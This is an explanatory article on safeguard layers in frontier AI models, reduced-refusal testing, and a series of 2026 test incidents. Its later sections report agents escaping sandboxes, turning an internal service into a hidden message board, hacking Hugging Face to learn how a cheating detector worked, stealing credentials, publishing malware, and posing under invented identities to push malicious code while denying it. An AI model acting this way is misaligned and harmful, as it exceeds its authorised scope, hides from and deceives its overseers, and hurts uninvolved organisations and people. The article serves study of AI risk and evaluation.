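# Default refusals and reduced-refusal testing in frontier AI models

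## What default safeguards are and what a reduced-refusal test switches off

Companies release frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, with safeguards that keep most people from getting dangerous help, such as working attack code or advice on growing a pathogen. They also test their models with some of those safeguards off, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have done the task. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under such a test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI described the models as running "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

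A refusal occurs when a model declines to carry out a request or give the information asked for, and the user cannot tell what caused it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) identifies two sources. One is training, which changes the model's weights so that it declines, and the other is separate classifier models, which trigger a canned answer when they detect something harmful. "Reduced refusals" could therefore describe an ordinary model with the classifiers off, a different version of the model that seldom declines anything, or both.

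OpenAI said in its July statement that the test ran without the classifiers that block risky cyber work in the released product. In its August technical report, it added that the models also lacked the usual system prompts and "auto-review", a check on an agent's actions. It is less clear whether the weights had been through less refusal training than the public version. OpenAI says in the report that research workloads often lack both the safety classifiers and the safety training of its external products, but it doesn't say which of the tested models, if any, lacked that training.

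### The layers between a user and a dangerous answer

Suppose an ordinary user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find and exploit a flaw in a named company's server. Codex is running GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, gives an unusually full account of the safeguards against such requests. The order below is slightly simplified, since some of the checks run at several points.

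OpenAI first checks the user's account. It keeps track of suspicious activity, and an account with a bad record may face stricter blocking or lose access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains how this works for developers who reach the models through its programming interface (the API). If suspicious activity passes a certain threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the developer's whole organisation, or only the user responsible if the developer labels its users with identifiers. Users whose identity and purpose OpenAI has verified get looser limits. The user in the example has a clean record and no special status, so the request goes on.

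The request next reaches the input classifier, which here consists of two models. A fast one checks whether the text concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. This text plainly does, so it goes to a slower "safety reasoner" that matches the content to a list of threats and blocks anything in the high-risk part of the list. On a test set that OpenAI made deliberately hard, the system caught 74.9% of the dangerous cyber prompts, 79.8% of the dangerous cyber answers, and 80.6% when both were counted together, compared with 94.8% in biology. These results mean that a cleverly worded version of the request has a fair chance of getting past the classifier, although they are not rates for everyday traffic.

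A request that reaches the model comes with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words. The model also runs inside a harness, the software that gives it its tools and limits. The system prompts in Codex encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, but OpenAI uses lighter, generic prompts when it tests research models. The same model can therefore receive the same request with quite different instructions.

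The next layer, refusal training, is the only one in the model itself. OpenAI's cyber policy allows GPT-5.6 to teach security, debug, and help a person look for vulnerabilities in code. It rules out, among other things, long autonomous vulnerability research and chained attacks on live systems that belong to third parties. The model should therefore help a user find holes in their own code but refuse to attack somebody else's server. This training can fail against "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on a set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher-risk, so this layer depends partly on the account checks.

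If the model starts to comply anyway, output classifiers can still stop the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol has "activation classifiers", small models that monitor the patterns of numbers inside the main model as it writes. When those patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user and runs a separate check on the content. If the check confirms the harm, the answer ends. Otherwise, the text resumes. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because the internal patterns differ between models.

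With an agent, the danger may come from a command it runs rather than from what it writes to the user. Codex therefore offers auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and either asks the user to confirm them or blocks them. The API does not include auto-review, and OpenAI tells developers to build their own system that checks each proposed action against the approved scope, pauses ambiguous actions for a human, and stops when no reviewer is available. With Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all tool-using work by outside customers, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This monitor looks for unauthorised conduct by the model, whatever the user asked for.

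The last layer is monitoring after the fact. An attacker might split the job into twenty questions, each innocent enough to pass. OpenAI runs automated and sometimes human reviews across conversations to look for repeated attempts at chaining exploits or a drift towards harm. It can then restrict, suspend or ban the account.

OpenAI justifies having so many layers by arguing that real help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker who needs a new trick for each one soon finds the work slow and expensive. A "universal" jailbreak weakens this defense because one trick works on many requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found such jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Its testers could see the exact policy wording and the classifiers' verdicts during testing, which no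 real attacker can. OpenAI worked to close the specific holes they reported, but the institute expected similar ones to turn up.

### Which layers a test leaves on

Bowen and colleagues call a model "pre-mitigation" if it has no safety measures applied and refuses nothing, and "post-mitigation" if it has been through safety training or sits behind filters. Pre-mitigation results therefore estimate what someone could do with unrestricted access. Post-mitigation results are most useful when the model tested has the safeguards it will be released with. Bowen and colleagues take the term "pre-mitigation" from OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, an early reasoning model, in which OpenAI reported the two sets of results side by side.

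The prefix is a little misleading because developers often teach a model to refuse in the same round of training that makes it useful. In that case, no earlier snapshot exists that is capable but doesn't yet refuse, so they have to make one deliberately. They train this helpful-only model to help with any request, without training it to avoid harm. The name probably goes back to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues there described training an assistant to be helpful and harmless, with separate data for each aim. A model trained on the helpfulness data alone is literally helpful-only.

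Dividing models into those before and after mitigation doesn't account well for one common arrangement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models kept their safety training but ran without the public product's classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic says these were not helpful-only versions. Read literally, the definition in Bowen and colleagues makes them post-mitigation models because they had been through safety training, even though they lacked most of the safeguards an ordinary user would encounter.

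The table sets this arrangement beside three others. It describes typical cases, and individual tests vary.

| Layer | Released product | Classifiers off, refusal training intact | Helpful-only model | Open-weight model altered after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | On | Waived for the tester | Waived for the tester | None |
| Input and output classifiers | On | Off | Usually off | None, unless a host adds them |
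| System prompt and harness | The product's own | Usually the test's own | Usually the test's own | Whatever the user chooses |
| Refusal training | On | On | Left out or removed | Trained away |
| Review of an agent's actions | In some products | Only if the tester adds it | Only if the tester adds it | Only if the user adds it |
| Later monitoring | On | Varies | Varies | None by the developer |
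| Containment | Depends on product and customer | The tester must supply it | The tester must supply it | Up to whoever runs it |

Testers use the second arrangement to measure either a model's capability or its tendency to refuse, depending on the questions they give it. Anthropic used it to find out how well Claude could attack. OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content on Astra "without system-level safeguards" to learn how well the model's own refusals hold up.

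OpenAI also has something close to the helpful-only column. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested what OpenAI calls a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with the biological content filters disabled. OpenAI doesn't define "railfree" there, but it probably means that most of the model's refusals were removed. This vagueness is common. Bowen and colleagues complain that Anthropic used to report on "low-refusal" models without saying how often they still refused, and that Meta described tests "without guardrails" in which the models kept declining requests. If a model still refuses occasionally, its score is harder to interpret than the label suggests.

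The last column differs from the rest because users can remove the safeguards themselves. Anybody can download an open-weight model's weights and run it without the developer's account checks and classifiers, and further training can undo its refusals. When Bowen and colleagues retrained models from Meta's open Llama 3 family to be roughly helpful-only, refusals fell sharply while accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry held steady. Those questions test a narrow kind of knowledge and don't measure performance on long practical tasks. Still, for a developer about to publish weights, the result makes the helpful-only column the more realistic description of what the public will get.

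The OpenAI runs of July 2026 fall somewhere between the second and third columns. The classifiers, the production system prompt and auto-review were all off, but OpenAI has not made clear what state the refusal training was in.

### Refusals, behavioural limits and containment

A model has at least three safeguards that can be switched off separately, and they deal with different dangers. People often speak of a model with "the safeguards off" as if there were only one switch.

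In a misuse refusal, a model declines a request because fulfilling it could help somebody do harm. A test of attack skills has to prevent these refusals. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running in July, requires the model to write a working exploit for a known software flaw, so a model that declines scores zero.

Behavioural limits concern how an agent carries out a task it is permitted to do. It should keep to its assigned target, leave alone any passwords it finds, and stop if the task turns out to be impossible. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between malicious people using a model and a model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. Measuring exploit skill doesn't require an agent to ignore the limits of its assignment. In practice, though, behavioural limits and safeguards against misuse tend to be removed together, because a test environment that drops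 the production setup loses the cautionary system prompt and the action review along with the blocking classifiers.

There is some evidence that a model can show what it can do without being reckless. After July, OpenAI planted decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks and set the cyber safeguards to observe without blocking. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of these tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. This is thin support, since it is one result from the company selling the model, and OpenAI later warned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

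Containment, which is separate from both of these, means the technical barriers that keep a model under test away from outside systems whatever the model is inclined to do. A sealed virtual machine without internet access is one example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the missing production safeguards, the lack of monitoring of the models' reasoning and the failed sandbox as separate problems. The models reached the open internet through an unknown flaw in the one service that the sandbox let them reach, not because OpenAI had chosen to give them access. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The Claude models had their refusal training throughout, but it didn't make up for the missing barrier.

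Two disputes follow from this, and they are easy to confuse because both concern the same layers. The first is about how many safeguards a developer should remove during testing to get an accurate measurement, which ones could stay on without distorting it, and how strong the containment must be beforehand. The second is about how strict the defaults should be in the released model for unvetted members of the public, when the server named in a request might belong to the user or to a stranger.

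## The case for testing models with weaker refusals

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for the US government. Developers frequently give it "models that have reduced or removed safeguards" so that it can evaluate national-security risks thoroughly, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* (2026). OpenAI gave much the same reason for its July test.

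Several arguments support that reason, and a reader can accept one while doubting another. Testers want a score that refusals haven't lowered. They also want to know what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, how much protection a model needs, and whether its existing protection has any effect.

### How refusals distort a score

Suppose a hypothetical model can solve half of a set of 100 hacking tasks, but refuses 60 of them at random and solves about 20 of the 40 it attempts. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the model scores about 20%, although it can solve 50% of the tasks. The score is the true success rate multiplied by the share of tasks the model attempts, here 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

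The error can also reverse a trend. Suppose the developer improves its refusal training, and its next model can solve 70 of the tasks but refuses 80 of them. The new model would score about 14% and appear to be a weaker hacker than the old one, even though it is considerably better.

Counting only the tasks a model attempted gives the right score if the refusals fell at random, as they did for the first model, which solved 20 of the 40 tasks it attempted, or 50%. Suppose instead that the set contains 50 easy tasks, of which the model can solve 40, and 50 hard ones, of which it can solve 10. It still refuses 60 tasks, but 45 of them are hard, perhaps because those look more like real attacks. It then attempts 35 easy tasks and 5 hard ones and solves about 29, for a score of about 73%. If it had refused 45 easy tasks and 15 hard ones, the score would have been about 28%. The tester can't know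 whether the score is too high or too low without seeing how the model does on the tasks it refused.

Testers can avoid some of these problems without removing refusals by asking questions that bear on dangerous knowledge but are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of nearly 4,000 such questions, all multiple-choice, on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the companies' unrestricted models, so they tested the released versions with WMDP's chemistry questions and found almost no refusals.

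This objection to reduced-refusal testing is reasonable when the danger lies in what a model knows, but much weaker when it lies in what a model can do. A tester can ask about a toxin's chemistry in an innocent way, but a benchmark such as ExploitGym requires a working exploit, which has no innocent version. The argument that refusals hide ability is therefore strongest for long practical tasks, including the cyber tests that went wrong in July. Removing a model's refusals may itself change how well it performs, so whether the resulting score is accurate is a separate question.

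### The safety gap in open-weight models

The researchers behind the chemistry test work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and later measured how much refusals conceal in open-weight models. Their paper, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), compared models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families with and without their safeguards. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights.

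The researchers measured each model's accuracy on the WMDP questions and its compliance, the share of openly dangerous questions it answered. To keep refusals from affecting accuracy, they took whichever of the four possible answers the model gave the highest probability, even where it would have declined if left to write freely. To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 new questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and had another AI model judge whether each response complied. They multiplied accuracy by compliance to get what they call "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference in this number between the original model and the stripped one.

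In the Llama-3 family, accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while the models without safeguards answered up to 95%. A model with 85% accuracy would therefore score about 0.04 with its safeguards, at 5% compliance, and about 0.81 without them, at 95% compliance.

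For most of the original models, the combined score stayed below 0.05 whatever their size. The larger models had more knowledge, but they also refused, so a tester who looked only at the released versions would have seen almost no change with size. This resembles the invented pair of models above, except that here the refusals cancelled out the growth in ability rather than reversing it. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied much more often than its relatives even with its safeguards in place. The Qwen-2.5 models, which went up to 72 billion parameters, also showed a gap that widened with size.

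The scale of the combined score is slightly misleading, because a model that knew nothing and refused nothing would still score 0.25 by guessing at random among four answers. After a correction for guessing, the Llama-3 models went from knowing about 40% of the material to about 80%. The correction makes the growth in knowledge look larger than raw accuracy does, and makes the smallest models look less dangerous.

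A harder problem is that the score combines a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions with its accuracy on harmless quiz questions, and the model may do worse on the dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would then overstate the danger. They know of no benchmark that pairs realistic high-risk requests with expert answers, and they note that publishing one could be a security risk. They also studied only two model families, with fairly simple safeguards. Training designed to resist tampering might leave a smaller gap, although they cite later work that found such training brittle.

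Like the same group's earlier Llama 3 test, the study is good evidence that refusal training in these models suppressed answers without removing knowledge. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the models could help someone do with their refusals removed.

### What an attacker could get

A released model's score measures what people can do with it while its safeguards hold. Bowen and colleagues want developers to plan for those safeguards failing, and they list several ways that could happen. Users may find jailbreaks. Some companies let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, and researchers have repeatedly got past the moderation on those services. Thieves or insiders may take the weights.

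Theft is the clearest case, because someone who steals a model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Refusal training is the only safeguard left, and the FAR.AI results suggest that it might offer little protection against someone who can alter the weights.

The jailbreak case is less clear. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, which is a strong reason not to assume that the safeguards will hold. But a jailbreak doesn't necessarily give an attacker the unrestricted model. An attacker who has to keep finding new tricks over a long attack gets something between the restricted and unrestricted models. A developer who assumed the unrestricted score for every user would overestimate the danger from most of them.

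Bowen and colleagues would probably accept this, since they present unrestricted testing as a way to approximate the worst case. In their view, tests of the protected model can only give a lower bound on the harm, because nobody can try every jailbreak. Testers of the unrestricted model may also miss better prompts or tools, so an attacker with more time could get more out of the model than they did. Bowen and colleagues suggest treating these results as lower bounds too, and leaving a margin for what the testers missed.

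They also concede that the testing creates a risk. A company that makes a helpful-only version for its tests then has to store it, and a thief who takes that version doesn't need to remove its refusals. Making it outside the company's usual training process may add to the danger. They propose strong security and restricted access, which is sensible, but the case for these tests then depends on how well a company can guard the model it is testing.

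### Matching the safeguards to the danger

Safeguards have drawbacks. A strict classifier blocks some legitimate work, and a company that keeps its weights secret gives up the benefits of openness. Safeguards do little good if a model can't do much harm, but a modest refusal rate may be far too weak if it can. A developer has to know how dangerous a model is before deciding how much protection to use, and the score of a model that refuses doesn't measure the danger.

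Bowen and colleagues work this out for four combinations of test results. In the table below, the rows show the result without safeguards and the columns show the result with them.

| | The released version reliably refuses | The released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Test without safeguards finds no dangerous ability | Release is probably safe, even with open weights | Release may be safe, but a more capable successor will need stronger safeguards |
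| Test without safeguards finds dangerous ability | API release may be safe with restrictions; the weights must stay secret and well guarded | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve |

The table shows why a high refusal rate isn't always necessary for safety (top row) or sufficient for it (left column). A developer that tested only the released version would know its column but not its row. It could not tell a harmless model from a dangerous one that refused, even though the two call for opposite decisions about publishing the weights.

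Bowen and colleagues tried this by placing four models of the time in the table. They estimated unrestricted ability from accuracy on the roughly 400 WMDP chemistry questions. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on accuracy, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the 39 requests, and the other three models with 10–15%.

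If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, o1 and GPT-4o need different treatment even though they are equally capable. The advice for o1 is to guard its weights and look for ways around its refusals, while GPT-4o should not be available in any form until OpenAI strengthens its safeguards. If accuracy of up to 80% is acceptable, all four models could be released, and GPT-4o's compliance becomes a warning about its successors.

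The result depends heavily on where the cutoff lies, and Bowen and colleagues chose both cutoffs only for illustration. The evidence is also thin, since a single answer out of 39 moves the compliance rate by about 2.6 percentage points. The researchers warn against treating the figures as definitive. The exercise does show that the measurement can't settle the decision alone, because someone still has to decide how much ability is too much. Developers try to do this with the capability thresholds in their policies.

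### Measuring what a safeguard does

A test with safeguards on can't by itself show that the safeguards did anything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model completes 3 of 100 malicious tasks with its safeguards on. If it completes 4 with them off, the safeguards stopped one task, and the model wasn't capable enough to do the other 96. If it completes 60 with them off, the safeguards stopped 57.

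A developer can also measure how much each layer of safeguards contributes by running the tasks with every layer off, then with only the refusal training on, and then with the classifiers added. This matters when the layers fail in different ways. For example, an attacker who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

Bowen and colleagues consider an objection based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to this objection, a developer needs to show either that the model lacks dangerous abilities even without safeguards or that the safeguards reliably hold, but not both. They reply that a developer should still test refusals on a harmless model, because its next model may be dangerous and may depend on the same methods.

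The objection is partly right. If a model really can't do the dangerous task, the developer can release it without a perfect account of how well its safeguards work, and the extra test is useful for later models. But the objection doesn't justify avoiding reduced-refusal testing altogether, because showing that a model lacks an ability requires making it try, which depends on such a test. The alternative, showing that the safeguards hold, is difficult because nobody can test every jailbreak.

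All these arguments concern misuse. Bowen and colleagues say that their position doesn't address models that deceive their testers or pursue their own aims, and that such models need other kinds of evaluation. The case for switching off a model's refusals therefore doesn't extend to its behavioural limits.

### What companies publish

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues compared the leading companies' disclosures and found that they rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. The o1 system card was their best example of reporting both. The rest left out one set of results, and sometimes nearly everything.

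Google reported dangerous-capability tests only for the protected version of Gemini 1.5, which it said refused more often than earlier models, though it gave no rates. Bowen and colleagues thought this especially worrying because Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on any data, so they could easily remove the protection. Anthropic, by contrast, tested low-refusal versions and reported whether they had crossed certain thresholds, but it didn't report how well the safeguards on its released versions worked.

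Meta said in one sentence that Llama 3.1 405B gave malicious actors no meaningful advantage, but didn't make clear which version it had tested. Alibaba published a brief safety evaluation of the protected version of Qwen-2, and DeepSeek published none for its V3 model. Outside testers mostly didn't test versions with weaker refusals. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (as it was then called) both tested protected versions, possibly because they couldn't get the others.

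Bowen and colleagues would let companies publish only whether a model crossed each threshold, because detailed results could help an attacker. Companies would send the methods and figures confidentially to a government body, which would then write a public summary. The researchers also want governments to have the right to test the unrestricted models themselves, so that officials don't have to rely on a company's word.

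OpenAI's 2026 system cards meet some of these requests. The "railfree" tests and the separate results for classifiers and refusal training go well beyond what Google or Meta published in the 2025 comparison. But they don't yet provide the comparison in the example above, because the catch rate on hard prompts and the ability score on biology tasks use different questions. A reader can't subtract one from the other to find how much danger the safeguards removed.

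### Government access to versions with fewer safeguards

US government access began with Anthropic and OpenAI, under agreements that NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced in 2024. The institute was later renamed CAISI. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements by then, so all five major US developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026). Participation was voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent basis in law.

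By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST says that developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but it doesn't say how many evaluations used such versions or what "reduced" meant. Evaluators from across the government could take part, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings. This is an advantage over testing by the company alone, since some of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons-related answer is presumably secret.

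CAISI's position has become much less secure since then. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The order directs security agencies to build a classified test of cyber abilities and has the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST has only a consulting role. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licences. Developers who take part would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The federation objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

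Later in June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. They also told it to take down the May announcement, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI was still evaluating models internally. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

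The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), said that the unit's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. La Nación's version of the report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), adds that the unit still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some critics fear that officials could soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

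Outsiders also have a hard time telling what the government now asks companies to hand over, including whether its voluntary testing framework calls for versions with fewer safeguards. The White House finished the framework in August but had not made it public in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. By early November, the administration had declined to give key documents about it to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

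The secrecy most weakens the argument that testing would inform the public. Officials can still learn what a model can do and tell the developer privately. But the proposal from Bowen and colleagues relied on a government body publishing a summary in place of the dangerous details that companies would keep from the public. Without that summary, the public has only the company's own account.

The European Union has stated the idea more openly. The second draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Bowen and colleagues quote, would have had developers compare a model's risk "with and without safety and security mitigations". The European Commission published the final code in July 2025. As part of monitoring after release, signatories agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version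 if one exists. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and Article 92 lets the authorities evaluate a model directly, through an API or other technical means, when the information a company has supplied is not enough.

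## The July 2026 incidents and the case for limits on such tests

Bowen and colleagues worried in 2025 that thieves might steal the unrestricted models companies make for their tests. A different danger appeared between April and July 2026, when models under test attacked real companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests. The testers found out days or months later. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each published a detailed account.

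### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure the most they could do in an attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model of similar scale that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents. It let some of the agents in the test reason for far longer than its products allow.

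The test ran without the production classifiers, system prompts and auto-review. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that Sol was the publicly available model with its cyber classifiers off. As they understand it, the research model wasn't helpful-only either. OpenAI redacted some of what they wrote about how it trained the research model, so it remains unclear how much refusal training that model had.

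OpenAI intended the agents to have no direct internet access. They could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, but OpenAI didn't expect them to get beyond it or use it to communicate with one another.

The July incidents followed two months of warnings. On May 8, in a training run, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet. The agent couldn't reach them, so it tried to break through the package service, and failed. On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database file and left a note on the service asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and going online without permission.

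On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to the test. They saw the agents using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic brought the service down on July 4. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Agents regained access to the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

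OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents didn't know at the time about the message board or what it meant. The June 27 decision is hard to defend on that ground, because the responders on duty knew about the board.

From July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found a new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on Sol.

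OpenAI said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found a different reason in the agents' written reasoning. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task, but they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They broke in mainly to learn how that scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

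The agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's live systems on July 11. Once they could run commands there, they took less than 13 hours to go from one machine to administrator access across several clusters. By July 13, they had downloaded four private code repositories, copied some users' private data, and taken credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging. They altered one private repository, but the change never reached a released product. During the attack, they got into four accounts on four other services using credentials left exposed online.

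Hugging Face noticed the attack first and stopped it. When it announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On July 19, an alert went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking the company's own research systems, where they went on to read 956 stored secrets. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, which connected the two investigations a week after the attack ended.

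The counts of agents and messages are probably about right. Wijk and colleagues traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their roughly 1,300 transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The agents' aims are less certain. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and had the right to redact their report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

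### Claude in tests run by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 cyber test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It groups these into three incidents, each involving a different organisation and a different Claude model.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure hacking skill by giving the model a fictional scenario and asking it to retrieve secret information, called the flag, from another machine. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran the environment. In these tests, Claude kept its safety training but ran without the public product's classifiers and monitoring. In its instructions, Anthropic called the environment a simulation and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding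 between the two companies, the internet connection was open and neither company knew it.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real site instead, and broke in. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on.

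Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company that automatically scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure.

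In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had identified the target as real, though Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but nobody had noticed any of them before Anthropic began its search on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day and had found all three incidents by the next. It notified the organisations on July 27. Neither of the two it could reach had detected the intrusion.

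Other developers' models had also attacked real systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had broken into a website with the same name as a fictional target. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, recorded a similar case where a Meta model compromised another organisation's systems. Google's Gemini gained access to three companies' systems in May, and Google says the model stopped each time. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular told reporters that all these breaches were part of the same issue.

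### AISI's test on the open internet

On July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI began a routine test of its own to compare a new cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with one it already used. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made a total of 122 attempts.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as trusted testers may do. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had given the agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could and could not use the internet.

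In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The agent seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task, according to excerpts from AISI's technical report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and posted a supportive review under one of its invented identities. The agent also sent real people harmful files and left accounts and instructions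 in public for other agents working on the same challenge.

GPT-5.6 Sol did less. It used an access token that a Claude agent had left publicly accessible, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

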